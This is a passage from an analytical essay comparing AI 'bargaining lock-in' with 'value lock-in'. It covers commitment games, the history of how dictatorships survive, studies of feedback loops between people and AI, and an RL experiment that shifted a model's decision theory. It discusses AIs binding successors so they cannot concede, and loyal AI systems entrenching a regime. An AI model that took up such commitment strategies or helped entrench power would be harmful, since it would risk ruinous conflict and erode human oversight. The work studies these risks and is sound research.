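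The policy also works only if the other agent is still free to respond. If Alice has already bound herself to demand 60%, she can't concede to Bob with any probability. DiGiovanni argues that a policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or if rivals reliably adapt to it. To avoid being exploited, Alice doesn't adapt her policy to Bob's, so she can't be very confident that he will adapt his to hers.

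A commenter on Samin's post made a similar point about symmetry. Both the target of a threat and the threatener want to hold firm while the other adapts. Some factors might favour targets, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but others might favour threateners.

Other readers pointed out that any sensible driver swerves to avoid a boulder, which gives a threatener a reason to behave like a boulder. Samin replied that an agent should avoid natural boulders but resist anyone who has become a boulder to exploit it. To do this, Alice has to know why Bob is so stubborn, which is harder to judge if training made him that way. If an accident in training left Bob with a fixed demand for 60%, nobody chose it as a threat, but his developers may have noticed that it worked in his favor and left it in place.

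Alice also has to know what a fight is worth to Bob. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about its rival's payoffs never to give in to threats, but this makes war certain if the rival has already committed. Repeated offers are also a problem. If Alice accepts a 9–1 split in Bob's favor half the time and otherwise agrees to an even split in the next round, Bob averages 7 out of 10. She can prevent this by refusing all later offers, but then she loses good deals with rivals who had an honest reason to improve their first offer.

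Some parties might reject even a procedure that would prevent the worst outcomes. Yudkowsky proposed that each side start from the outcome it considers fair and then offer a series of alternatives, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until they meet. Neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI called Friendly proposing this to a misaligned one called Clippy. Clippy refuses because it is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and fears that Friendly would demand more if the procedure made a clash less dangerous. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be hard to verify.

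Greater capability helps with some failures of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. Better ways of making promises could solve this, because both players want the same agreement. They may not help Alice and Bob, who want different agreements and each face a rival that is also becoming more capable.

The same limit applies to the suggestion that an AI could act as a wiser version of its past self would have wanted, ignoring any information that would weaken its position. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent a commitment made out of ignorance, such as one by an AI that had never considered some impartial way of dividing a resource. But if Alice and Bob both ignore each other's demands, they are playing Chicken again. Wiser agents can correct an oversight, but they may still knowingly take the same gamble.

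### Whether capable agents would reason alike

If Alice and Bob reasoned in exactly the same way, each could assume that the other would make the same choice, and both could settle on a fair demand. Some people therefore hope that capable AIs will converge on one decision theory.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. An open box beside it contains $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed one. Logical decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, and its supporters point out that people who do so end up with more money. They infer that competition will favour agents who think this way.

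DiGiovanni is sympathetic to taking one box but rejects the inference. An agent that follows causal decision theory and expects to face such a problem can commit in advance to taking one box and become just as rich. DiGiovanni also cites Bell and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, one family of reinforcement learning methods can only settle on taking both boxes. DiGiovanni's two-phase model of bargaining therefore doesn't assume that AIs will converge on any particular decision theory.

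Even if more capable successors shared a decision theory, they might still use different decision procedures. A decision procedure includes everything that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice, such as how it models the dispute, which facts it notices and how it approximates calculations it can't do exactly. Alice might treat a dispute over a distant star system as a property claim, while Bob treats it as the first round of a longer contest. Neither could then safely assume that the other would choose as it did, even though they shared a decision theory.

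Capable agents tend to adopt the same methods when one works best for everyone, as in weather forecasting, but the best way to bargain depends on the other bargainers. An AI that has mostly met rivals who concede will learn to demand a lot, while one that has met stubborn rivals may learn to compromise. Both could be very good at dealing with the agents they know. DiGiovanni expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more agents will accept them, but doubts that every AI with values unlike ours would find the risks of conflict too high.

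### The regress in choosing a fair rule

Torges argues that if two AIs with different standards of fairness try to agree on a common one, they only move the dispute, which leads to "incompatibility problems all the way down". Suppose the AIs are Alice and Bob, and one standard gives Alice 60% of a resource while another gives her 40%. Alice will prefer the first and Bob the second. They could look for a rule for choosing between standards, but that rule will also favour one of them, so they will have to bargain over it as well, and the same problem will arise with any further rule.

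Torges thinks two AIs might escape the regress by asking what conditions any reasonable standard should meet and accepting a result that both find tolerable, but sees no guarantee that training will produce AIs that reason this way.

The regress can end, because people often settle such disputes without agreeing on first principles. Alice and Bob could toss a coin to choose between the two standards, which would give each of them 50% on average. But Alice might hold out for a coin weighted in her favour, and they would be bargaining again. The regress ends when both would rather settle than hold out, which depends on what they want and what they expect of each other as well as on how clever they are.

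Torges thinks today's developers may be better placed than their successors to agree on a bargaining standard, because they know less. If two developers can't tell which standard will favour whom, each standard gives both an expected share of 50%, and they only need to pick the same one. Later AIs that can work out who gains will have a difference of 20 percentage points to disagree over. Torges also expects people to care more than AIs would about avoiding catastrophe, relative to winning a larger share.

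Young (1989), whom Torges quotes, similarly observed that human negotiators who already know the full range of possible deals concentrate on getting the best one for themselves. Negotiators who don't know the range have a reason to look for deals that benefit both sides and are less likely to reach a stalemate, although they may miss some of the possible gains.

This is the opposite of the usual advice about values, where ignorance is a reason to wait. But ignorance is a problem in bargaining too, since developers who can't foresee how a standard will work may choose a bad one. Torges also doesn't assume that developers will agree. Two labs in a close race may each fix their choice before seeing the other's.

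### What a successor could still undo

Values might be easier to correct than bargaining policies, because an agent can change its own values if it decides they are mistaken, but an agent that regrets a commitment can't undo one its rival has made. This comparison is an inference from the two literatures, and both parts of it need qualifying.

An agent that judges everything by its current values will often see nothing to correct. If it does change its mind, it changes only its own conduct. If an AI turns against the constitution it enforces, thousands of loyal copies may outvote and reset it. In a world of many powers, a country that reforms its own values does not change those of its rivals.

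On the other hand, a single agent can sometimes prevent a war by conceding. If Bob is bound to demand 60% and Alice is free to accept 40%, his mistake leaves her with a tenth of the resource less than an even split would. The worst outcome requires both to be unable to concede. But an AI may bind its successor to stop it from conceding, since rivals can exploit an agent that will lower its demand. If the commitment works well, a wiser successor can't easily undo it.

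Two AIs in danger of fighting share a motive to avoid a ruinous war, unless one of them is spiteful, whereas a dictator and his critics may share no such motive. If one AI finds a safer way to bargain, it therefore has something to offer the other, but mainly before they commit to bargaining policies.

More capable successors may not have long to correct an early mistake in bargaining policy. If a bad constitution lasts a million years, successors can argue against it throughout that time if it allows dissent, but two AIs with incompatible demands might go to war within days. Successors could prevent that war only if they arrived before the AIs committed to their demands, and DiGiovanni points out that AIs don't have to be especially good at bargaining to gain enough power for a high-stakes dispute.

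### Leaving the problem to later AI systems

Another commenter on the 2026 agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out themselves, and thought researchers had more useful things to do. DiGiovanni agreed that AIs will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help. But AIs or the people overseeing them might mistakenly rule these out before then, and it is unclear whether general progress in AI will produce careful reasoning about new ways to bargain. DiGiovanni thinks the stakes are large enough that making a good outcome somewhat more likely is worth the effort.

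It makes sense to leave a problem to later AIs if they can find and check the answer and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. Building better tools for verifying commitments is a good example. The case is weaker if the answer depends on where the reasoner starts. When it was suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, DiGiovanni asked whether that would be a reason not to delegate such work to AIs. A more capable AI with different starting assumptions might only reach a different answer faster. The agenda raises the same concern about decision theory, where an AI's attitudes don't correct themselves and may depend on what earlier AIs or people happened to believe.

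Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument about values without moral realism has the same structure. In both cases, more intelligence helps an agent see what follows from its assumptions but may not give it a reason to adopt anyone else's. Developers can leave many of these questions to later AIs, but those AIs can't choose whether they start out free to revise their founding values or already bound to a demand.

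## What history, experiments and current AI models show

No one has yet observed an AGI enforcing a constitution for a century or two AIs fighting over incompatible demands, so the evidence for both kinds of lock-in is indirect. It comes from the history of regimes, from games that people play for money, and from experiments on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Such evidence can show that a value or a way of bargaining forms early, spreads, or resists change. Lock-in requires resistance to change, which is the hardest of these to test. A bargaining policy has to resist change only until the dispute occurs, so a short experiment could in principle be more informative about bargaining than about values.

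### Why past regimes fell

History seems to be evidence against the idea that a regime could last forever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute past instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, changes in technology or society, and rebellion. They argue that all of these might matter less after AGI, so past failures are only weak evidence about the future. Their argument is more convincing for some causes than for others.

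The economist Bryan Caplan regards succession as the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. In extracts from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. A regime that shields its future leaders from foreign ideas will fall dangerously behind if it has freer rivals. Caplan concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the main political danger is movement towards a world government.

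A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime, however. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87% of these cases, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary from Michigan State University. When autocratic leaders left in other ways, such as a coup or civil war, the regime survived in only 43%.

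This comparison doesn't show that a leader's death makes a regime more stable. When a coup happens, some of the leader's supporters have usually already turned against him, while a dictator who dies in office has mostly kept their loyalty. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz infer that such a dictator leaves behind people who benefit from the system and have a strong incentive to agree on a successor.

Their finding is also compatible with Caplan's argument, because they measure whether a regime survives, not what it does. Communist parties stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died, so both successions count as continuity even though policies changed enormously. An 87% survival rate per succession is also far from lock-in. If every succession carried the same independent risk, a regime whose leaders all died in office would have about a 50% chance of surviving five successions and a 25% chance of surviving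 ten.

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The data cover 4,587 years of rule, or about 16 years per regime, though some regimes began before 1946 or were still in power in 2010. About 45% of leadership changes brought down the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

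Estimates of how stable autocracy is depend on what researchers count. Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules, often informal, that determine which group leaders come from and whose interests they represent. In 1979, for example, Iran went from a monarchy to rule by clerics, who arrested most of the old elite still in the country. Iran was autocratic before and after, but it had a new regime with very different policies. According to Geddes and colleagues, researchers who count only transitions to democracy overestimate the survival of autocratic regimes by 100%, while those who treat every change of leader as a change of regime underestimate their stability by about 50%. This matters for lock-in because a feature as broad as "not a democracy" can persist while the people in power and their values change completely.

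### Whether AI would remove these causes

Of the reasons dictators lose power, ageing is the one AGI could most obviously remove, but removing it might achieve little by itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that if nobody aged, dictators would rule for an average of only four years longer than the roughly 12 they do now. Sandberg attributes this to the ambitious people around dictators, who usually get rid of them before they can die of old age. A dictator's risk of losing power starts high, falls as he eliminates his rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age.

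An average can hide the rare rulers who matter most. One reader of Sandberg's result pointed out that perhaps 2% of dictators could keep control of a country for more than a thousand years if they didn't age, and that the historical data probably couldn't reveal this. Every ruler in the data aged, so none could have ruled that long.

Still, if the people around a dictator are the main threat to him, AGI would help him more by replacing them than by keeping him alive. Forethought distinguishes coups that soldiers or officials join, or fail to stop, from revolts that could succeed even if soldiers and officials opposed them. AI systems that faithfully pursued the regime's goals would prevent such coups, and a regime far stronger than its population could defeat the revolts. If the AI systems instead obeyed whoever held the passwords, an ambitious official could still take over by stealing the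 passwords, and would then have an army that never refuses orders.

AGI doesn't by itself remove foreign rivals. Removing them would take a dominant power or a world government. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the lack of a world government so far is weak evidence about whether there will be one, because governing the whole world only recently became technologically possible.

New technology has changed values as well as governments. Agriculture brought larger groups of people together, which favoured hierarchy and probably weakened egalitarian values. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that they would end earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a rival overtake it. But AGI would probably speed up invention first, so a regime that tried to fix its values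 soon after AGI arrived would do so during the most disruptive period in history.

The record of past regimes therefore gives reasonable support to the view that a dominant institution with loyal AI could avoid the usual causes of collapse. It gives much less support to the view that a country with AGI could avoid them while facing several strong rivals.

This history matters for bargaining mainly because leaders fear losing power. Geddes and colleagues cite several studies in which dictators who feared punishment after leaving office were more likely to start wars. They also give preliminary evidence that punishment is more likely when the dictator's regime falls with him than when it survives, and more likely when another autocracy replaces it than when a democracy does. A dictator who expects to lose both his office and his life if he makes a humiliating concession has less to lose by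 fighting. If so, a regime that AI had made secure might be more willing to compromise abroad, though also much harder for its own people to remove. This is an inference, and data on wars don't show how many began because someone had fixed a demand in advance.

### What people learn before they bargain

The ultimatum game gives more direct evidence about bargaining, because a player who refuses an offer turns down money to uphold a standard. In the research by Henrich and colleagues (2005) that Torges cites, average offers usually varied by about 6 percentage points among Western students, but by 32 points across the fifteen small-scale societies. Anyone who studied only students would have badly underestimated how much human standards vary.

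The meta-analysis that Torges cites, by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004), found cultural differences only among responders. Responders matter more than proposers for the argument about AI, since a low offer does no damage unless someone rejects it. Suppose a proposer from a place where people usually offer and accept 25% meets a responder from a place where people refuse anything below 40%. Both leave with nothing, although each might have reached a deal with someone from their own place.

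These results support the claim that agents can enter a dispute with different standards they acquired earlier, but they don't show that those standards are hard to change. The proposer who loses one deal might offer 40% next time, and an average for a whole society doesn't measure how firmly any member holds to that standard. A better test would give people from different societies repeated chances to adjust to each other and measure how many deals they lost before adjusting.

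Studies that pair people from different cultures come closer to this. According to a 2011 review by Matsumoto and Hwang that Torges quotes, most of them found less cooperation, although a few found no difference. But the cause could be distrust of strangers rather than incompatible standards. To separate these explanations, researchers could pair people who seem foreign to each other but share a standard of fairness. If they still failed to cooperate, distrust would be the more likely cause. Distrust can also lead to conflict, but it is a different problem, and better information might fix it.

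### Beliefs that pass between people and AI

Chatbots learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this loop could entrench a population's beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes dominant and persistent. This is broader than value lock-in because it can involve factual mistakes and needn't last millions of years.

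In one mathematical model, many people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. All of them keep taking measurements, which contain random errors. At each step the AI combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result, and people combine the broadcast with their own measurements. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what they told it. So they count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

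Suppose there are *N* − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old evidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is 0.9, an error in the early measurements loses more than 99% of its influence after 50 trips. If it is 1.1, the error's influence grows more than a hundredfold, while new measurements keep arriving at the same rate and can't outweigh the error. Qiu and colleagues prove that above 1, the group has zero chance of ever settling on the truth. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

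The proof, however, assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating them. People also tend to give each source less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues add that people check facts and that some AI abilities don't come from human data, both of which work against lock-in.

They then simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from a Reddit forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, each group ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, opinions started out split between two camps, with an average close to 0.5, and clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

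This is evidence that beliefs can spread through such a loop and become more extreme. It is weaker evidence that they would then resist correction, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and never gave them new facts that contradicted the group's view. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such facts, since a belief isn't locked in if people drop it as soon as they see good evidence against it.

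The third part of the study uses WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts close together. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts in users' messages tend to be, and focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion.

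Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people who used GPT-4 but rose among people who used GPT-3.5-turbo. The dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model provide a more informative test. People's interests usually change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates would suggest that the new version contributed to it. The trend bent downwards at all three switches that the researchers could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures also pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

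Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure what caused the drops. For example, a new version might be better at certain tasks and so attract a narrower range of questions. Even if the new versions did narrow what people wrote about, people could write about fewer moral topics without holding fewer moral views. The study gives some reason to worry about a loss of diversity, but it can't show that anyone's values have become fixed.

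Other experiments show more clearly that AI can change what people believe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites work by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. The effect lasted at least two months, which is evidence of persistence, but only over a tiny fraction of the time that matters for value lock-in. The conversations also weakened entrenched beliefs, which is the opposite of what lock-in requires.

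Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model a subtler danger from personal assistants. An assistant that learns its user's values and helps the user act on them may hold the user to values that no longer suit the world. In the model, new conditions move the user's values a fraction *w* of the way towards those that would now work best. The assistant pulls them a fraction α of the way back towards its estimate of the user's values, which it updates by a fraction λ at each step.

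If we ignore other people's influence and random changes, and let conditions shift by a constant amount *v* per step, these rules imply that the user's values end up behind by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α/λ).

If α is 0.2, an assistant that updates quickly (λ = 0.5) leaves its user 1.4 times as far behind as someone without an assistant, while one that updates slowly (λ = 0.02) leaves its user 11 times as far behind. In both cases the user's values still change as fast as the world does, so they are delayed rather than locked in. If the assistant never updates, the gap keeps growing. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that assistants should adapt, and warn of a "trust trap", in which user and assistant agree so well that neither notices they have lost touch with everyone else. The model isn't based on data from real users, so it can be used to identify a risk but not to estimate its size.

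### How training can change a model's decision theory

An experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese language model, is more relevant to bargaining. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained the model on games against copies of itself. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. A player following causal decision theory defects, because its choice can't affect what its copy does. A player following evidential decision theory cooperates, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose.

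The training rewarded defection even though everyone would have done better if all had cooperated. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem, scored each answer by how it would have done on average against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect, a cooperator scores about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07, while the average is 0.5. Training therefore makes defection more common until all 16 answers defect and each scores 0.

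The training changed Kimi's stated views on decision theory as well as its behavior, although it included no such abstract questions. Afterward, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On a benchmark of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers switched from the evidential view to the causal one and only 2 switched the other way. This supports Torges's suggestion that an AI could acquire part of its approach to bargaining as a side effect of which other agents it trains with.

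The change depended on wording, however, so it was not yet a fixed policy. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when they asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose members mostly favour cooperation in this game, recommends irrational behaviour in it, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. The researchers also designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they say that later training might easily reverse it. In general, later training removes some traits, merely hides others, and leaves some almost untouched, so nobody can assume that an early accident will last or that it will disappear.

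The game also leaves out most of what makes bargaining dangerous. The copies couldn't threaten each other, make binding promises or choose between several reasonable divisions. The experiment shows how training can affect an attitude that matters in bargaining, but not how often two AIs would commit to incompatible demands.

### Whether such attitudes correct themselves

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda cites Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. An AI that keeps losing points to its own copies has an obvious reason to change how it reasons, but *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains why the correction would be incomplete. In a hypothetical case, an AI that follows causal decision theory has a chance to rewrite itself before someone copies it. Each copy then gets its own chance to rewrite itself, and the two copies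 play the game that Kimi played.

Before it is copied, the AI can see that rewriting itself to cooperate with its copy will cause both copies to cooperate, which earns each of them 1 point instead of 0, so it makes the change. If it misses that chance, each copy later sees that rewriting itself won't affect the other, and both defect. More generally, an AI of this kind would rewrite itself to take account only of what its choices could still cause at the moment of the rewrite, so it would cooperate with copies made later but keep its old reasoning towards copies that already exist.

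*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats this inconsistency as a serious fault in causal decision theory, but notes that some of the theory's defenders accept it as rational. An AI that agreed with them would see no mistake to correct. The order of events could therefore matter in bargaining, even for a very capable AI. By causal reasoning, two AIs that already exist and can't inspect each other would gain nothing from rewriting themselves to cooperate. If each could verify the other's changes, they would have a reason to make them, because an AI's change could influence what its rival does.

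This argument is theoretical, and the evidence from current models is more hopeful but ambiguous. On the benchmark used on Kimi, models with a better understanding of decision theory also tend to prefer the evidential view, with a correlation of about 0.8 across all the models its developers tested. The correlation is 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. If better reasoning explains the pattern, capable AIs may come to agree without anyone's help. But newer models may instead have been trained on more writing by the same authors, or on one another's output. In that case, the models agree because an attitude has spread from a few sources, and they might have agreed just as readily on a worse one.

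### The evidence set against the claims

| Evidence | Bears on | Forms early? | Spreads? | Resists change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 dictators who died in office (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) | Institutions | Not tested | Not tested | 87% of regimes survived the next year, but their policies could change |
| 280 autocratic regimes (Geddes and colleagues) | Institutions, and bargaining indirectly | Not tested | Not tested | Poorly: about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime |
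| Sandberg's estimate for rulers who don't age (Forethought) | Institutions | Not tested | Not tested | Only four more years in power on average |
| Ultimatum games across cultures (Torges) | Bargaining | Yes, standards differ between societies | Not tested | Not shown |
| Model and simulation of feedback between people and AI (Qiu and colleagues) | Values and beliefs | An early error can dominate in the model | Yes, among simulated agents | Only in the mathematical model |
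| WildChat conversations (Qiu and colleagues) | Values and beliefs | Not tested | Mixed signs of falling diversity | Not shown |
| Model of personal assistants (Tomašev and colleagues) | Values | Assumed | Assumed | Delay if the assistant updates, a growing gap if it doesn't |
| Kimi K2.6 trained against copies (*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*) | Bargaining, indirectly | Yes, as a side effect of training | To new questions, not to other models | Not tested, and sensitive to wording |
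| Reasoning about an AI that can rewrite itself (*Toward Idealized Decision Theory*) | Bargaining, indirectly | Assumed | Not addressed | Partly, in theory |

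## Which kind of lock-in is more likely

"Lock-in" could describe both a bargaining policy that stays the same for a week and a constitution that lasts a million years. Bargaining lock-in is more likely under this broad definition, because nearly every AI that deals with others will carry some habits from one dispute to the next, while nobody has ever made values permanent. It is harder to say which kind of lock-in is more likely to do great harm.

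### Being fixed and doing harm

Fixed values may be good or bad, depending largely on who fixes them. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill thinks people who end up as global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also wouldn't have to defend his moral views to anyone who disagreed, so he would have less reason to reconsider them. A coalition that permanently guaranteed basic human rights would also lock in values, but the effects would probably be good.

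Whether value lock-in is harmful also depends on what counts as harm. Some fixed values would make the future worse than if people had left the question open, but many more would only prevent it from being nearly as good as it could be. If that counts as harm, most early value lock-in would be harmful, because few people today know what a nearly ideal future would look like.

A fixed bargaining policy does no harm until it meets an incompatible one, and even then the loss depends on what each side does when talks fail. If two AIs leave a disputed star system empty, they lose the use of that system. Carrying out threats could be much worse. If each unit of resources spent carrying them out did enough harm to cancel the good done by 50 units, spending 2% of all resources this way would cancel all the good that the other 98% could do.

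Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay on compromise shows how much this depends on one's moral view. If there is a limit to how good the future can be, and bad things subtract from good ones without counting for much more, a mostly great future is still likely even if some threats are carried out. But suppose good and bad things count separately, each up to its own limit, and the limit on the bad is at least as large. A big enough civilisation would probably reach both limits, and its future would have zero net value at best.

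### How long each has to last

If there is a constant chance *h* each year that someone revises a feature of the world, the chance that it survives for *t* years is

(1 − *h*)^*t*.

A bargaining policy with a 10% chance of revision each year has a 59% chance of surviving five years. That may be long enough to cause a war if a dispute arises in that time. Its chance of surviving fifty years is only about 0.5%.

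Values need to be far more stable than bargaining policies to count as locked in. To have even odds of lasting a million years, they must have a yearly chance of revision of about 7 in 10 million. The Kim dynasty had ruled North Korea for 76 years when the career-advice group 80,000 Hours published *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A regime with a 1% yearly chance of losing power would have a 47% chance of lasting 76 years. It would need to be about 14,000 times more stable to have even odds of lasting a million years.

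Assuming a constant yearly risk that lock-in ends makes value lock-in look less likely than it is. Under MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, that risk falls over time, and nobody knows how high it would be. Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of making revision practically impossible and a 90% chance of facing a constant 1% risk of ending each year. Its average risk is 0.9% a year, and a constant risk of 0.9% would give it essentially no chance of lasting a million years. Its actual chance is about 10%, because it would survive if it made revision practically impossible. The chance of very long lock-in therefore depends mostly on whether someone can achieve near-perfect stability, and hardly at all on how long regimes usually last.

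With bargaining, the question is whether a serious dispute arrives before a revision does. If both arrive at random, disputes at an average rate of *d* per year and revisions at a rate of *h*, the chance that a dispute comes first is

*d* / (*d* + *h*).

If a policy is revised once every ten years on average and a serious dispute arises once every five, the chance that a dispute comes before the first revision is two-thirds. With one dispute every fifty years, the chance is one-sixth. These figures slightly understate the danger, because a revised policy could clash with a rival's as badly as the old one did.

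A war can do permanent damage even if the policy that caused it is temporary. If two AIs fight and the loser's values disappear from the world, the winner won't bring them back by adopting a more reasonable policy a year later. Attempts to impose values can also do permanent damage, even if the people imposing them can't control what later generations believe. MacAskill recounts how Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. The crusade lasted twenty years and killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

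If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. A war that caused the extinction would still have determined which species controlled the planet.

### What has to go wrong

Bargaining lock-in doesn't have to last as long, but it needs several other things to go wrong. At least two powers must be able to bind themselves, their policies must be incompatible in a dispute that matters, and both must fail to revise those policies in time. Finally, once talks have started, there must be nothing to rescue them, for example a concession or a fallback less destructive than war. Clifton points out that agents that can share information and make binding promises always have some way to keep the peace, unless their preferences are entirely opposed. However, they may fail to coordinate on it.

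The ability to commit may be the easiest of these conditions to meet. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AIs can rewrite themselves in detail or read each other's code. An AI might bind itself well enough by handing over to a successor that its developers trained to follow a particular decision theory.

Harmful value lock-in requires a ruler or group that is secure enough to fix its values, tries to do so, succeeds in making them last, and has values bad enough to do great harm. People who are nothing like dictators might also try to lock in their values. In their Forethought report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People who are very unsure what they want might still try to protect the conditions for thinking about it. A very rich society could also more easily spare the resources needed for stability.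 People who already have most of what they want could contribute without giving up much, and people who want as many resources as possible used well, however far in the future, would consider stability essential. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think disagreement between powerful groups is a bigger obstacle than the resources required.

The table multiplies the probabilities of these conditions together, using two sets of invented numbers. Each number is the chance that a condition holds if the ones above it in the same group do.

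| Condition | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is secure enough to fix values | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| They try to | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The values last | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The values do great harm | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Harmful value lock-in** | **0.027** | **0.16** |
| Several powers can bind themselves | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Their policies clash in a major dispute | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Nobody revises a policy in time | 0.5 | 0.3 |
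| Nothing rescues the talks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Harmful bargaining lock-in** | **0.10** | **0.0135** |

Harmful bargaining lock-in is almost four times as likely as harmful value lock-in with the first set of numbers, and about a twelfth as likely with the second. Eight numbers differ between the sets, each by a factor of 1.7 at most, but the changes all shift the result in the same direction and together reverse the ranking. Nobody has good enough evidence to rule out either set, so a confident ranking based on this kind of multiplication would have little support.

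The number of powers probably matters most, because harmful bargaining lock-in seems more likely with several evenly matched powers, and harmful value lock-in seems more likely once one power clearly dominates. The same world could go through both stages, so the probabilities of "secure enough" and "several powers" can add up to more than 1.

The result also depends on whether the conditions fail together. An AI too rigid to revise its policy may also be too rigid to accept a last-minute compromise. In the second set, if nothing could rescue the talks after nobody revised a policy in time, the chance of harmful bargaining lock-in would rise from 0.0135 to 0.045.

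Repeated disputes could matter even more, since the table allows for only one. If the powers in the second set faced fifteen major disputes, each with an independent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 17%, slightly higher than the chance of harmful value lock-in. The disputes wouldn't be independent, since two AIs that settle the first few may have learned how to settle the rest. But a low risk in each dispute is not very reassuring if there will be many.

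### The conjunction rule

If a fixed bargaining policy were one kind of fixed value, bargaining lock-in couldn't be more likely than value lock-in, however convincing the story about two AIs that each demand 60%. A special case can't be more likely than the general case that includes it, just as snow tomorrow can't be more likely than snow or rain.

If a bargaining trait is permanent and agents value it for its own sake, such as spite that all powerful actors share forever, locking it in is a form of value lock-in and can't be more likely than value lock-in as a whole. A tactical demand that lasts a week isn't value lock-in, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of global value lock-in and, if it happens, a 1 in 20 chance that spite is among the values. The chance of permanent, universal spite is then 0.5%. But if there is also a 12% chance of a ruinous clash between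 tactical commitments, bargaining lock-in is more likely overall than value lock-in.

Under some definitions, the rule gives the opposite ranking. If fixing all of an agent's values also fixes its attitudes to fairness and revenge, then complete value lock-in is a special case of lock-in of those attitudes, so it can't be more likely.

The rule is more useful as a warning about detailed stories. It is easy to imagine a dictator who fills every government post with copies of himself, or two successors that can't back down from demanding 60%. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less likely. Either kind of lock-in could happen in many less dramatic ways.

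### Published estimates

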